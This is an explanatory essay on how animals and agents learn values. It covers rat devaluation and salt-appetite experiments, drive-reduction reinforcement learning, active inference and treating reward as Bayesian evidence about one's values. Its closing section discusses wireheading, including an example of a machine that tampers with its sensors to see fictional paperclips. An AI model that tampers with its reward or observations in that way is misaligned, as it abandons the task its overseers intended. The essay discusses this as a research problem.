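A fixed prior against illness seems to explain the rats' behaviour easily, given that they had learned that sugar water leads to illness. Balleine and Dickinson called this the signalling account, and in 1991 they found a way to test it. If a rat has learned that sugar water leads to illness, it should work less for it straight away, without tasting it again.

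Researchers trained thirsty rats in one session to press a lever for sugar water, made them ill, and later let them press the lever again. The lever delivered no sugar water during this test, so the rats had to rely on what they had already learned. Only the rats that had tasted the sugar water again after their illness and before the test pressed less.

Balleine and Dickinson concluded, following Garcia, that the change takes two steps. The illness alters how the rat will react to the taste, but the rat discovers this only when it next tastes the sugar and finds it disgusting. They call this discovery incentive learning. The two-step account also fits a 1981 experiment in which Adams and Dickinson paired sugar pellets with illness several times and found that rats then pressed less for them. Those rats had encountered the pellets again between illnesses, so they had already had a chance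 to learn that the taste now disgusted them.

Robert Rescorla reported contrary results in 1992 and 1994. His rats could press a lever or pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. After one of these foods was paired with a single illness, the rats did less of the action that had produced it, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close each action came to the food, and they tested this in experiments in 2005.

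Their rats had to perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the rest did the reverse. In the test without sugar, the rats that had been ill straight after the session performed the second action less than the rats injected six hours later, but performed the first action just as much.

In a second experiment, all 16 rats were ill right after the session. The next day, the experimenters removed the levers and chains and gave half the rats 30 small servings of sugar water and the other half plain water. In a later test, the rats that had retasted the sugar water pressed the lever less than the others. When the experimenters brought the sugar water back, both groups disliked it equally, so the extra tasting had not simply strengthened the aversion.

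This is a problem for any model in which the rat plans ahead. Pressing the lever is useful only because it lets the rat pull the chain and get sugar. A rat that planned ahead and knew enough to stop pulling the chain would have no reason to keep pressing the lever. The counting rule fits the result even less well, because under that rule 30 more servings should have made the rats want sugar more.

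Balleine and colleagues favour a two-process explanation. The chain is so close to the food that seeing it excites the rat through simple association, and illness removes this excitement at once. Pressing the lever depends instead on the value the rat remembers sugar having when it drank some. They also consider a single process, in which the rat connects the lever with vaguer features of the sugar that become unpleasant only when the rat tastes it again. Brain lesions support the two-process explanation. Damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, stopped cues from invigorating rats' actions but left the rats sensitive to a food's loss of value. Damage to a neighbouring part had the opposite effect.

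Incentive learning also occurs without illness, when an animal's hunger changes. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, review experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food while hungry. Once well fed, the rats pressed as much as before until they had eaten that food while full. Rats that learned while full did not press more when hungry until they had eaten the food while hungry. The same holds for changes in thirst, for drugs, and for warmth and sex as rewards. Dickinson and Balleine had already concluded in *Motivational control of goal directed action* (1994) that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

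Even the link between hunger and food seems to depend on experience. Burton and Balleine describe rat pups that looked for food when deprived of it only if they had eaten while hungry before, and the same was true of water and thirst. This fits Pezzulo and colleagues' hierarchy, in which the bodily set point is innate and everything above it is learned. But their hierarchy does not imply that an adult rat, which has been hungry and full many times, must learn the link again for each new food.

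### When rats carry on regardless

A well-trained rat sometimes keeps working for a devalued food even after tasting it. Pezzulo and colleagues attribute such habits to the high precision of low-level predictions. Burton and Balleine give a more traditional explanation, in which rewards strengthen a direct link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it. This link contains no information about the food, so a change in the food's value cannot affect it.

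Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, propose that long training may instead make the animal's expectation of the food less specific. A rat that expects "something tasty" rather than a particular pellet will keep working after that pellet has become disgusting. They compare this to smelling food from a nearby building at lunchtime, which can make you hungry even if you cannot tell what is cooking. Unlike a habit, this kind of expectation still responds to general knowledge. For example, someone who reads that street food in London is unhygienic may stop finding its smell tempting.

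The usual account, in which animals first pursue the food and later acquire a habit, may also be too simple. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats at several points between 2 and 31 days of training, each time after an hour of eating their fill of the food. The rats were sensitive to this devaluation in the middle of training, but not at the start or late in training. If growing precision were the whole explanation, they should have been most sensitive at the start. Perhaps rats need several days to learn what each action produces before the food's value can affect what they do.

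### A lever that predicts salt

Rats short of sodium seem to be an exception to the rule that an animal must taste a food in its new bodily state before it revises how much it seeks that food. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three levers. Whenever the first lever slid into the cage, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by sugar water, and the third by nothing. The rats received the squirts whatever they did. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

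After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the hormonal signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they went on ignoring the third lever.

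When the salt water returned later that day, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as licking their paws, as before. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted salt that strong since the day of the test.

A stored value cannot explain this, because every value the rats had stored for the salt lever was bad. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which the current state of the brain modifies what the animal has learned:

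value now = (r + log κ) + γ · V(next)

Here r is the learned value of the cue, κ represents the bodily state, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose r is −3 and nothing comes next. In the normal state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the value stays at −3. If sodium depletion raises κ to 150, its logarithm is about 5, so the value rises to about 2 and the lever becomes attractive.

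But the rise in κ must apply only to cues for salt. If it applied to all cues, the third lever's value would rise from 0 to 5, making it more attractive than the salt lever. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that the rats remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, not just how bad the taste had been. The rats could then work out the value of that taste from their present need.

This result mostly fits the view that priors are fixed. A fixed prior about sodium creates an error when sodium runs low, and the lever signals salt, which would remove the error. But the rats had never been short of sodium, so they could not have learned that salt relieves the shortage. That link must be innate, which is surprising if rat pups have to learn that water relieves thirst.

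Approaching the lever also achieved nothing, because the lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. A model in which the rat chooses actions for their consequences can explain why the rat would welcome the lever, but not why the rat would chew it. Results are mixed when rats must act to get salt. Robinson and Berridge mention some rats that, in their first sodium shortage, did not work for salt until they had tasted it, and others that pressed more on a lever clearly associated with salt.

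Salt preferences can also change for longer. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, gave rats only a 2 per cent salt solution to drink for 24 hours and found that their appetite for salt was lower afterwards. A day of salty food did not change their preference, and neither did a day without water. If rats came to like salt more each time they tasted it, drinking the solution should have increased their appetite for it. A fixed sodium set point does not by itself explain why drinking salt had this effect and eating it did not.

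### Reward as a fall in bodily need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the value of an outcome from what it does for the body. They define an animal's drive D as its distance from its bodily set points:

D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over variables such as hydration, glucose and temperature, and n and m control how quickly drive grows as the animal moves away from its set points. Reward is the fall in drive that an outcome produces:

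r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the thirsty person's set point is 8 and her level is 5 (the earlier 80 and 50, divided by ten). Let n be 4 and m be 2, so that with only one need, drive is the square of the distance between her level and the set point. Each glass of water raises her level by 2.

| Glass | Level before | Level after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
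| Second | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 9 | 11 | 1 | 9 | −8 |

The same drink goes from very good to bad in three glasses without her having to learn anything new about water. Other needs also affect the reward. If she were also 3 points short of food, the first glass would lower her drive only from 12.7 to 9.1, and its reward would fall from 8 to about 3.7. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that strong needs suppress unrelated ones, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

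The set point, the exponents and the definition of reward are fixed, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determines them. The animal learns the values of actions from the rewards it receives. With a learning rate of 0.4, and ignoring later rewards, the value of an action that produces the first glass rises from 0 to 3.2. If this happens again the next day, the value rises to 5.1.

This handles both halves of Klein's water example in the same way as fixed priors about the body do. The model also avoids ending up like the agent that learned to like holes. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point with no information about the value of any action. Over a million steps, it settled near the set point and was never more than 40 units away.

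Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an agent discounts the future, maximising its total reward also minimises its total deviation from the set points. Without discounting, the intermediate rises and falls in drive cancel out, and the total reward is just the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent could then nearly die of thirst along the way without losing any reward.

The model also explains how animals prepare for a need before it arises. Rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the injections cooled them less and less. On the ninth day, they received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response because heating up in advance reduced its later deviation from its normal temperature.

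Drinks take time to reach the bloodstream, so the model assumes that animals estimate an outcome's effect from its taste. This explains why thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Animals may also work for saccharin, which contains no calories, because its taste leads them to overestimate its effect.

However, animals also overeat very tasty food when they do not need it. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin add a term T to the reward, which makes such food worth eating even when the body is at its set point. The added term is reasonable, but the value it represents does not come from reducing any drive, and the model does not explain how an animal acquires it.

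### Stored values and calculated values

Whether the drive model can reproduce the rat experiments depends on what the animal stores. Keramati and Gutkin simulate two versions. In the version reinforcement learning researchers call model-free, the animal stores a value for each action, built up from past rewards. In the model-based version, it stores which taste each action leads to and calculates the reward from its bodily state each time it chooses.

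The model-based version handles the salt lever well. Suppose a squirt of salt water seems to add 1 to the rat's sodium level. At the set point, this raises drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. If the rat is 3 points short of sodium, drive falls from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. The rat can work this out before tasting salt in the new state if it already connects saltiness with sodium. A model-free rat that carried over its stored value of −1 would avoid the lever until it had tasted the salt again. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses the same kind of drive function to model how need and taste combine in sodium appetite.

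Neither version easily explains incentive learning. A model-based rat should press less for food as soon as it is full, but real rats keep pressing until they have eaten the food while full. A model-free rat would also keep pressing if it carried over the value it learned when hungry. But it could lower that value only by pressing the lever and finding the food less rewarding, whereas the rats in the 2005 experiment changed their behaviour after tasting sugar in a cage with no lever. A rat seems to remember which food the lever leads to and a value for that food, which it updates only by eating the food.

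### Preferences that follow the body in active inference

Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive can be read as surprise if the probability of a bodily state is proportional to e^(−D). Reward is then the increase in the logarithm of that probability. In the example, the first glass takes the thirsty person to a state about 3,000 times as probable as her previous one. The set points play the same role as a fixed C over bodily states. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020), which extends the drive model, also describes choosing and learning as ways to minimise surprise. The main difference is that active inference doesn't need a reward signal, while Keramati and Gutkin's agent must calculate one to regulate its body.

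An active inference agent can respond to devaluation by changing what it expects from a food or by changing its preferences, C. A model with a fixed C that disfavours illness is equivalent to the signalling account, which predicts that rats will stop pressing without tasting the food. The agent in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) instead adjusts C to its hunger and thirst. Once either passes a critical threshold, the agent heavily penalises everything that would not relieve it.

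This agent resembles the rats with the salt lever, since its preferences shift with its inferred bodily state and it has nothing to relearn. Unlike the rats that learned to press while full, it finds food more attractive as soon as it infers that it is hungry. The experimenters also gave it the map and the effects of eating and drinking, which rat pups have to discover. The value profiles proposed in 2025 have a similar limit, since an agent that had never been short of sodium would have no profile for that state.

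Burton and Balleine find active inference unconvincing because it describes all these kinds of behaviour in the same terms. In their view, responses to cues change directly with bodily state, actions aimed at a goal change only after the animal has tasted the food, and habits do not change with the food's value. Giving an active inference agent a separate rule for each might fit the data well, but it would give up the single rule that Klein's challenge was about.

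### What the three rules can reproduce

| Finding | Fixed bodily priors | Counting outcomes | Drive reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One illness puts a rat off a taste | Yes, as learning about a means | No | Yes, if the taste comes to predict illness |
| The earlier action falls only after re-tasting | No, if the rat plans ahead | No, re-tasting should raise it | No, in either version |
| A salt cue attracts before re-tasting | Yes, with an innate link from saltiness to sodium | No | Yes, in the model-based version with the same link |
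| Habits survive devaluation | Only with an added account of habit | Yes, but so would pressing after moderate training | Yes, in the model-free version |

The counting rule fails most clearly, because the rats' values changed in the opposite direction from the one the counts predict. The other two rules work when a change in value follows from a bodily need, but they do not easily explain the case in which the rat has to taste the sugar again.

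Proponents of fixed priors could try to repair their account by making the fixed prior an aversion to disgusting tastes instead of an aversion to illness. Tasting the sugar again would then be ordinary learning about the world, in which the rat expected a pleasant taste, got a disgusting one, and changed its prediction. This explains why re-tasting matters, even when there is no lever in the cage.

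A rule for revising expectations can explain how the rat found out that the sugar now disgusted it, but not why the sugar had become disgusting. The sugar was the same as before, and the illness had changed the rat's reaction to it before the rat had any chance to revise its expectation of the taste.

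## Treating reward as evidence about one's values

The counting rule records that a rat drank sugar water but not the rat's disgust. If that reaction is the evidence, an agent might be able to learn values by Bayes' rule after all.

The blog post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggests that the brain treats reward signals, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence about what the person values, and then reasons from them in the ordinary way. The post offers this as an answer to a puzzle. People seem to have beliefs about their own values and to revise them much as they revise other beliefs. Someone might say, for example, that she thought she wanted to be a lawyer until she tried it. It is unclear how evidence about how things are could support such a revision, since values are about how things ought to be. A standard reinforcement learning agent also learns from reward, but it doesn't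 need beliefs about its own values to do so.

### Three bad dinners

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. A lodger's landlady serves a fish stew that the lodger has never tried, three evenings in a row. The lodger starts with even odds that the stew is good for her, meaning that it is something she values. A good dish makes for a pleasant meal with a probability of 0.8. A bad one does so with a probability of 0.3, since hunger or good company can rescue it. All three meals are unpleasant, so by Bayes' rule

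P(good) = (0.5 × 0.2³) / (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.7³) ≈ 0.02

She is also learning how often her landlady makes the stew. If she starts with a flat prior, where every frequency is equally likely, then after n evenings of stew in a row she assigns a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) to having it the next evening.

| Evenings of stew | Chance that the stew is good | Chance of stew the next evening |
|---|---|---|
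| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Both columns use the same three evenings and the same rule, but they move in opposite directions. The lodger comes to expect the stew and dislike it, whereas the diner in the Italian village came to like spaghetti because it kept having it.

Learning can also be much faster than this. Suppose a good dish would turn her stomach one time in a hundred, and a bad one half the time. If the first mouthful turns her stomach, the chance that the stew is good falls to 2 per cent.

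Klein's thirsty person can learn in the same way. Each dry day lowers her expectation of finding water, but gives her no evidence about what drinking is like because she isn't drinking. She gets that evidence when she takes a mouthful of water and it tastes foul.

### Whether the rule must be non-Bayesian

Junker and colleagues concluded that independent value learning needs a non-Bayesian rule, because preferences and beliefs updated by Bayes' rule on the same evidence will converge. This is a good objection to counting, which uses only what happened as evidence for both. But one of the lodger's estimates depends on whether the stew arrived each evening, and the other on how it felt to eat it.

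Weighing evidence differently for preferences need not be a relaxation of strict Bayesian updating, though Junker and colleagues treat it as one. Bayes' rule always weighs evidence differently for different hypotheses, according to how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence. The lodger needs separate evidence, and she can apply the same rule to all of it.

They also say that value learning will probably require representations of value that do not reduce to prior beliefs, and the example does not refute this. Believing that the stew is bad stops the lodger from eating it only because she prefers good dinners to bad ones. If she counts a good dinner as 10 and a bad one as −10, the expected value of the stew falls from 0 to about −9.5 over the three evenings, but she did not learn the values 10 and −10 from the dinners. A Humean can call this standing preference a desire and say that the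 lodger has learned only which dishes satisfy it.

### Choosing with an uncertain utility function

Decision theorists had similar models long before this debate. Standard theory assumes that people know their own utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much they want it. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot dropped this assumption in the 1970s and called the result adaptive utility. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese", and adds that nobody would test-drive a car if they already knew how much they would like it.

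Houlding writes the adaptive utility of an outcome r as

au(r) = Σ P(θ) · u(r | θ)

Here θ, the "state of mind", stands for one set of preferences the person might truly have. P(θ) is the probability that the person has those preferences, and u(r | θ) is the utility of r if so. Experience changes P(θ) by Bayes' rule, which changes the adaptive utility.

In Houlding's example, a woman choosing fruit for lunch has often eaten apples but never a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. For a single lunch, the apple is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. Over two lunches, eating apples is worth 1.2. If she tries the banana first, she can have another if she likes it and an apple if she doesn't, for an expected total of 0.5 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.3. She should therefore start with the banana, although she expects to enjoy it less. In *Some Examples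 of Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) describe such exploration as an investment that yields information.

Shoppers seem to behave a little like this. Houlding reports a study in which Erdem and Keane analysed three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers tried brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always bought the brand that seemed best at the time.

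Averaging over possible preferences requires putting the possible utility functions on a common scale. Doubling a utility function does not change how it ranks outcomes, so the doubled function represents the same preferences. But if we double only the function on which she loves bananas, the banana is worth 2 or 0, with an average of 1, and the apple is worth 1.2 or 0.6, with an average of 0.9. The banana is now better even for a single lunch. Houlding defines a common scale using hypothetical gambles, in which each prize is an outcome together with a set of preferences. The person choosing fruit could not learn how to rank these prizes by eating it. An agent that learns its values by Bayes' rule must therefore already have some way of comparing how much things would matter under the different preferences it might turn out to have.

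### How far to trust a feeling

A predictive processing theorist who wants to use reward as evidence must first explain what reward is, because Klein objected that the theory has no reward signals. In *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, Van de Cruys (2017) proposes an explanation that requires no additions to the theory. People feel good when their prediction error is falling and bad when it is rising. The feeling depends on how fast the error is changing, not on how large it is, so a very thirsty person can enjoy her first sip while she is still very thirsty. This resembles the idea that reward is a fall in bodily need, but Van de Cruys's account covers every kind of prediction, including those about jokes and stories.

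Some experiments fit this view. Monkeys will work for a cue that tells them sooner what reward is coming, even though it does not change the reward. People dislike conflicting stimuli, such as the word "red" printed in blue, but feel better after responding correctly to one than after an easy item. These results show that reducing uncertainty can be rewarding. They are weaker evidence that all reward works this way, and Van de Cruys knew of no direct neural evidence for the proposed computations.

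Walking down a street also reduces errors constantly, usually without much feeling. Van de Cruys therefore adds an idea from the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, that strong feelings arise when progress is faster or slower than expected. Suppose the thirsty person's error falls by 10 points in a minute. This feels good if she expected 5 and disappointing if she expected 15. Someone who always expects faster progress than she makes will often feel bad, even if she is doing very well.

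Feelings are harder to use as evidence when pleasure fades with expectation. If the lodger had liked the stew and eaten it every evening for a month, she would have come to expect the improvement it brought, and it would have pleased her less. Suppose the probability that a good dish pleases her had dropped from 0.8 to 0.3, the same as for a bad one. She could then no longer learn whether the stew was good from whether it pleased her. If she still assumed 0.8, she would gradually conclude that the stew had been bad all along.

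She can allow for such effects if she knows about them. Suppose she has a heavy cold, which gives any meal, good or bad, a 0.9 probability of being unpleasant. If she then finds the stew unpleasant, the probability that it is good stays at 0.5. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* treats a drug rush similarly. If half of a television screen turns blue, viewers assume that the set is faulty, not that half of the object on the screen has become a blue square. Someone who feels a rush after taking a drug can likewise attribute it to the drug, without concluding that her values have changed.

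Van de Cruys goes further and argues that people always misattribute their feelings to some extent, because a feeling comes from how well the brain is reducing errors, not directly from the object. He cites two patients who felt intense bliss during epileptic seizures, though nothing in their surroundings gave them reason to.

But correcting a belief doesn't always correct the reaction. Someone who fell ill after eating stew may still feel sick when she smells it and not want any, even if she knows that a virus made her ill and the stew was fine. So at least some of what people seek and avoid does not depend on their beliefs about what they value.

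### Learning a value or changing one

A Humean may object that "learning" implies a fact to be learned. If someone tries fish stew and dislikes it, she has found out what it is like to eat and now doesn't want it. She need not have disliked it all along without knowing.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* answers that people can learn about values even if values are, in a sense, fictional. Readers can learn about Harry Potter, and be wrong about him, because the books describe one fairly consistent boy. Similarly, the post says that a person has values to the extent that a single consistent set of values compactly describes her rewards. Whether a given person's rewards fit this description is an empirical question, and the post accepts that sceptics would be right about anyone whose rewards had no such pattern.

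The post uses the same test to distinguish learning about one's values from a change in them. Rewards that follow one pattern for years and then another, as may happen with age or pregnancy, indicate a change in values. Someone who thinks she wants power, and then finds that she is squeamish about trampling on others to get it, may realise that she would always have been squeamish. In that case, she had been wrong about her values, which had not changed.

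The test doesn't always give a clear answer. Rats avoid salt until they are short of sodium, then seek it, and one commenter on the post preferred to say that they valued a stable body throughout. The reply was that this is right if one set of values describes the rats' rewards more compactly than two sets would. For the person who came to care about fasting, the answer depends on what the early fasts were like. She may have discovered a value if they already gave her some satisfaction that she had overlooked, but if she felt only hunger and obedience, her values have changed. In that case, Bayes' rule could help her notice the change but would not explain it.

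Adaptive utility theory does not cover such changes. Houlding assumes that people have fixed true preferences that they cannot choose, much as Lewis assumed that the values of fully specified worlds stay fixed. Cyert and DeGroot thought their theory could explain fads, but Houlding thinks fads more likely come from real changes in what people want.

It is also unclear whether a person who kept reflecting on her values would settle on any particular set. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes traces everything people find good or bad back to innate drives, through a lifetime of learning. He points out that someone who comes to like a certain way of thinking will use it in her later reflections. Her conclusions may therefore depend on the order in which she considers things, or she may keep returning to the same views without settling on one. Another commenter on the Harry Potter post imagines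 a child whose friends admire hard work, and who comes to feel good about doing her duty. With different parents, she might have come to enjoy puzzles instead. In either case, her beliefs about her values could be accurate, but her upbringing would have shaped the feelings she uses as evidence for them.

Desires may still be open to criticism. Michael Smith, who proposed the test for direction of fit, still wants to explain what makes desires for things for their own sake open to reasoned criticism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier explanation and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If he is right, a person could have reason to change such a desire even when she has no hidden value to discover. The idea of a hidden value seems to me fairly natural for the taste of a stew, which depends on a tongue and a stomach that already existed, but much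 less natural for fasting.

### The link from feeling to value

The lodger learned from her dinners because she already took pleasant meals as a sign of a good dish. Suppose she had reversed the two probabilities, assuming that a good dish would please her with probability 0.3 and a bad one with probability 0.8. After three unpleasant meals, she would be 98 per cent sure that the stew was good.

More dinners would not correct her. If she starts with even odds, the overall probability of three unpleasant meals is about 0.18 whichever way round she has the numbers, and any other series of meals is also equally probable either way. She only observes whether a dish is good through how it feels, so she cannot check the link between the two. That link has to be a prior that she does not learn from her meals. Klein's dilemma therefore arises again at a higher level, because the state that lets her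 learn values cannot itself be revised.

The link from pleasure to goodness is still an improvement on the prior that the thirsty person would drink, which needed high precision to keep a drought from revising it. No dinner is evidence against the link, so it doesn't need high precision. The link is also very general. An agent that starts with it can learn about any number of foods, and evolution would not have to supply a list of exceptions.

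The drawback is greater for people who seem to revise the link itself. Byrnes describes a smoker who finds the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of being someone who wants cigarettes unpleasant. If both feelings are evidence about her values, she needs some way to weigh them. A commenter on the Harry Potter post similarly notes that some drug users call a drug wonderful while others say it is hijacking their reward system. The commenter thinks the difference is whether they like the idea of themselves taking it. If so, people partly use their values to decide which feelings count as evidence about their values.

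### Making oneself easy to satisfy

An agent that could freely revise the link between reward and its values could easily make itself content. The lodger, for example, could decide that an unpleasant taste is the sign of a good dish, and so be pleased with her landlady for serving unpleasant meals.

A related problem in AI is wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was supposed to encourage. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that uses reward only as evidence about an unknown true utility function and tries to improve the world by the standard of that function. They also require that the agent's actions not alter its belief about what the function is.

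Ordinary Bayesian updating meets an averaged version of this requirement. Before her first dinner, the lodger thinks the stew has a 0.5 chance of being good. She has a 55 per cent chance of a pleasant meal, which would raise that estimate to 0.73, and a 45 per cent chance of an unpleasant one, which would lower it to 0.22. The average is 0.55 × 0.73 + 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.5, the same as her starting estimate. Eating the stew may change her estimate, but she cannot expect it to raise or lower the estimate on average.

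Suppose she can take a pill that makes every meal pleasant. If she accounts for the pill, her estimate stays at 0.5, because the meal will be pleasant whatever the stew is like. If she ignores the pill, her estimate is sure to rise to 0.73. So she is protected only while she keeps the right probabilities for how feelings depend on values. An agent that could rewrite those probabilities at will would lose this protection.

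The January 2026 blog post that criticized active inference agents for never being unsure of their preferences discusses the same danger. In its AI example, a machine that wants to observe as many paperclips as possible could satisfy that preference by connecting its sensors to a simulator that shows it endless fictional ones. The post says there is a good reason to keep an agent's evolved priors fixed, but expresses doubt that they are enough to prevent this.

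It suggests that having conflicting preferences could help protect against one of them being badly chosen. For example, Alice wants to see herself as successful, so she plans to apply only to a university that is sure to accept her. But she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and she feels guilty about avoiding a more prestigious university. Her guilt may lead her to apply there after all, and so to become more successful.

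The idea is appealing, but the post offers no formal model of it. One commenter replied that people often fool themselves in this way, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The writer agreed that this is common, and said the puzzle was why people don't do it until it kills them. A second standard makes self-deception harder only if Alice cannot adjust it as easily as the first, and she could always find a friend who is easier to impress.
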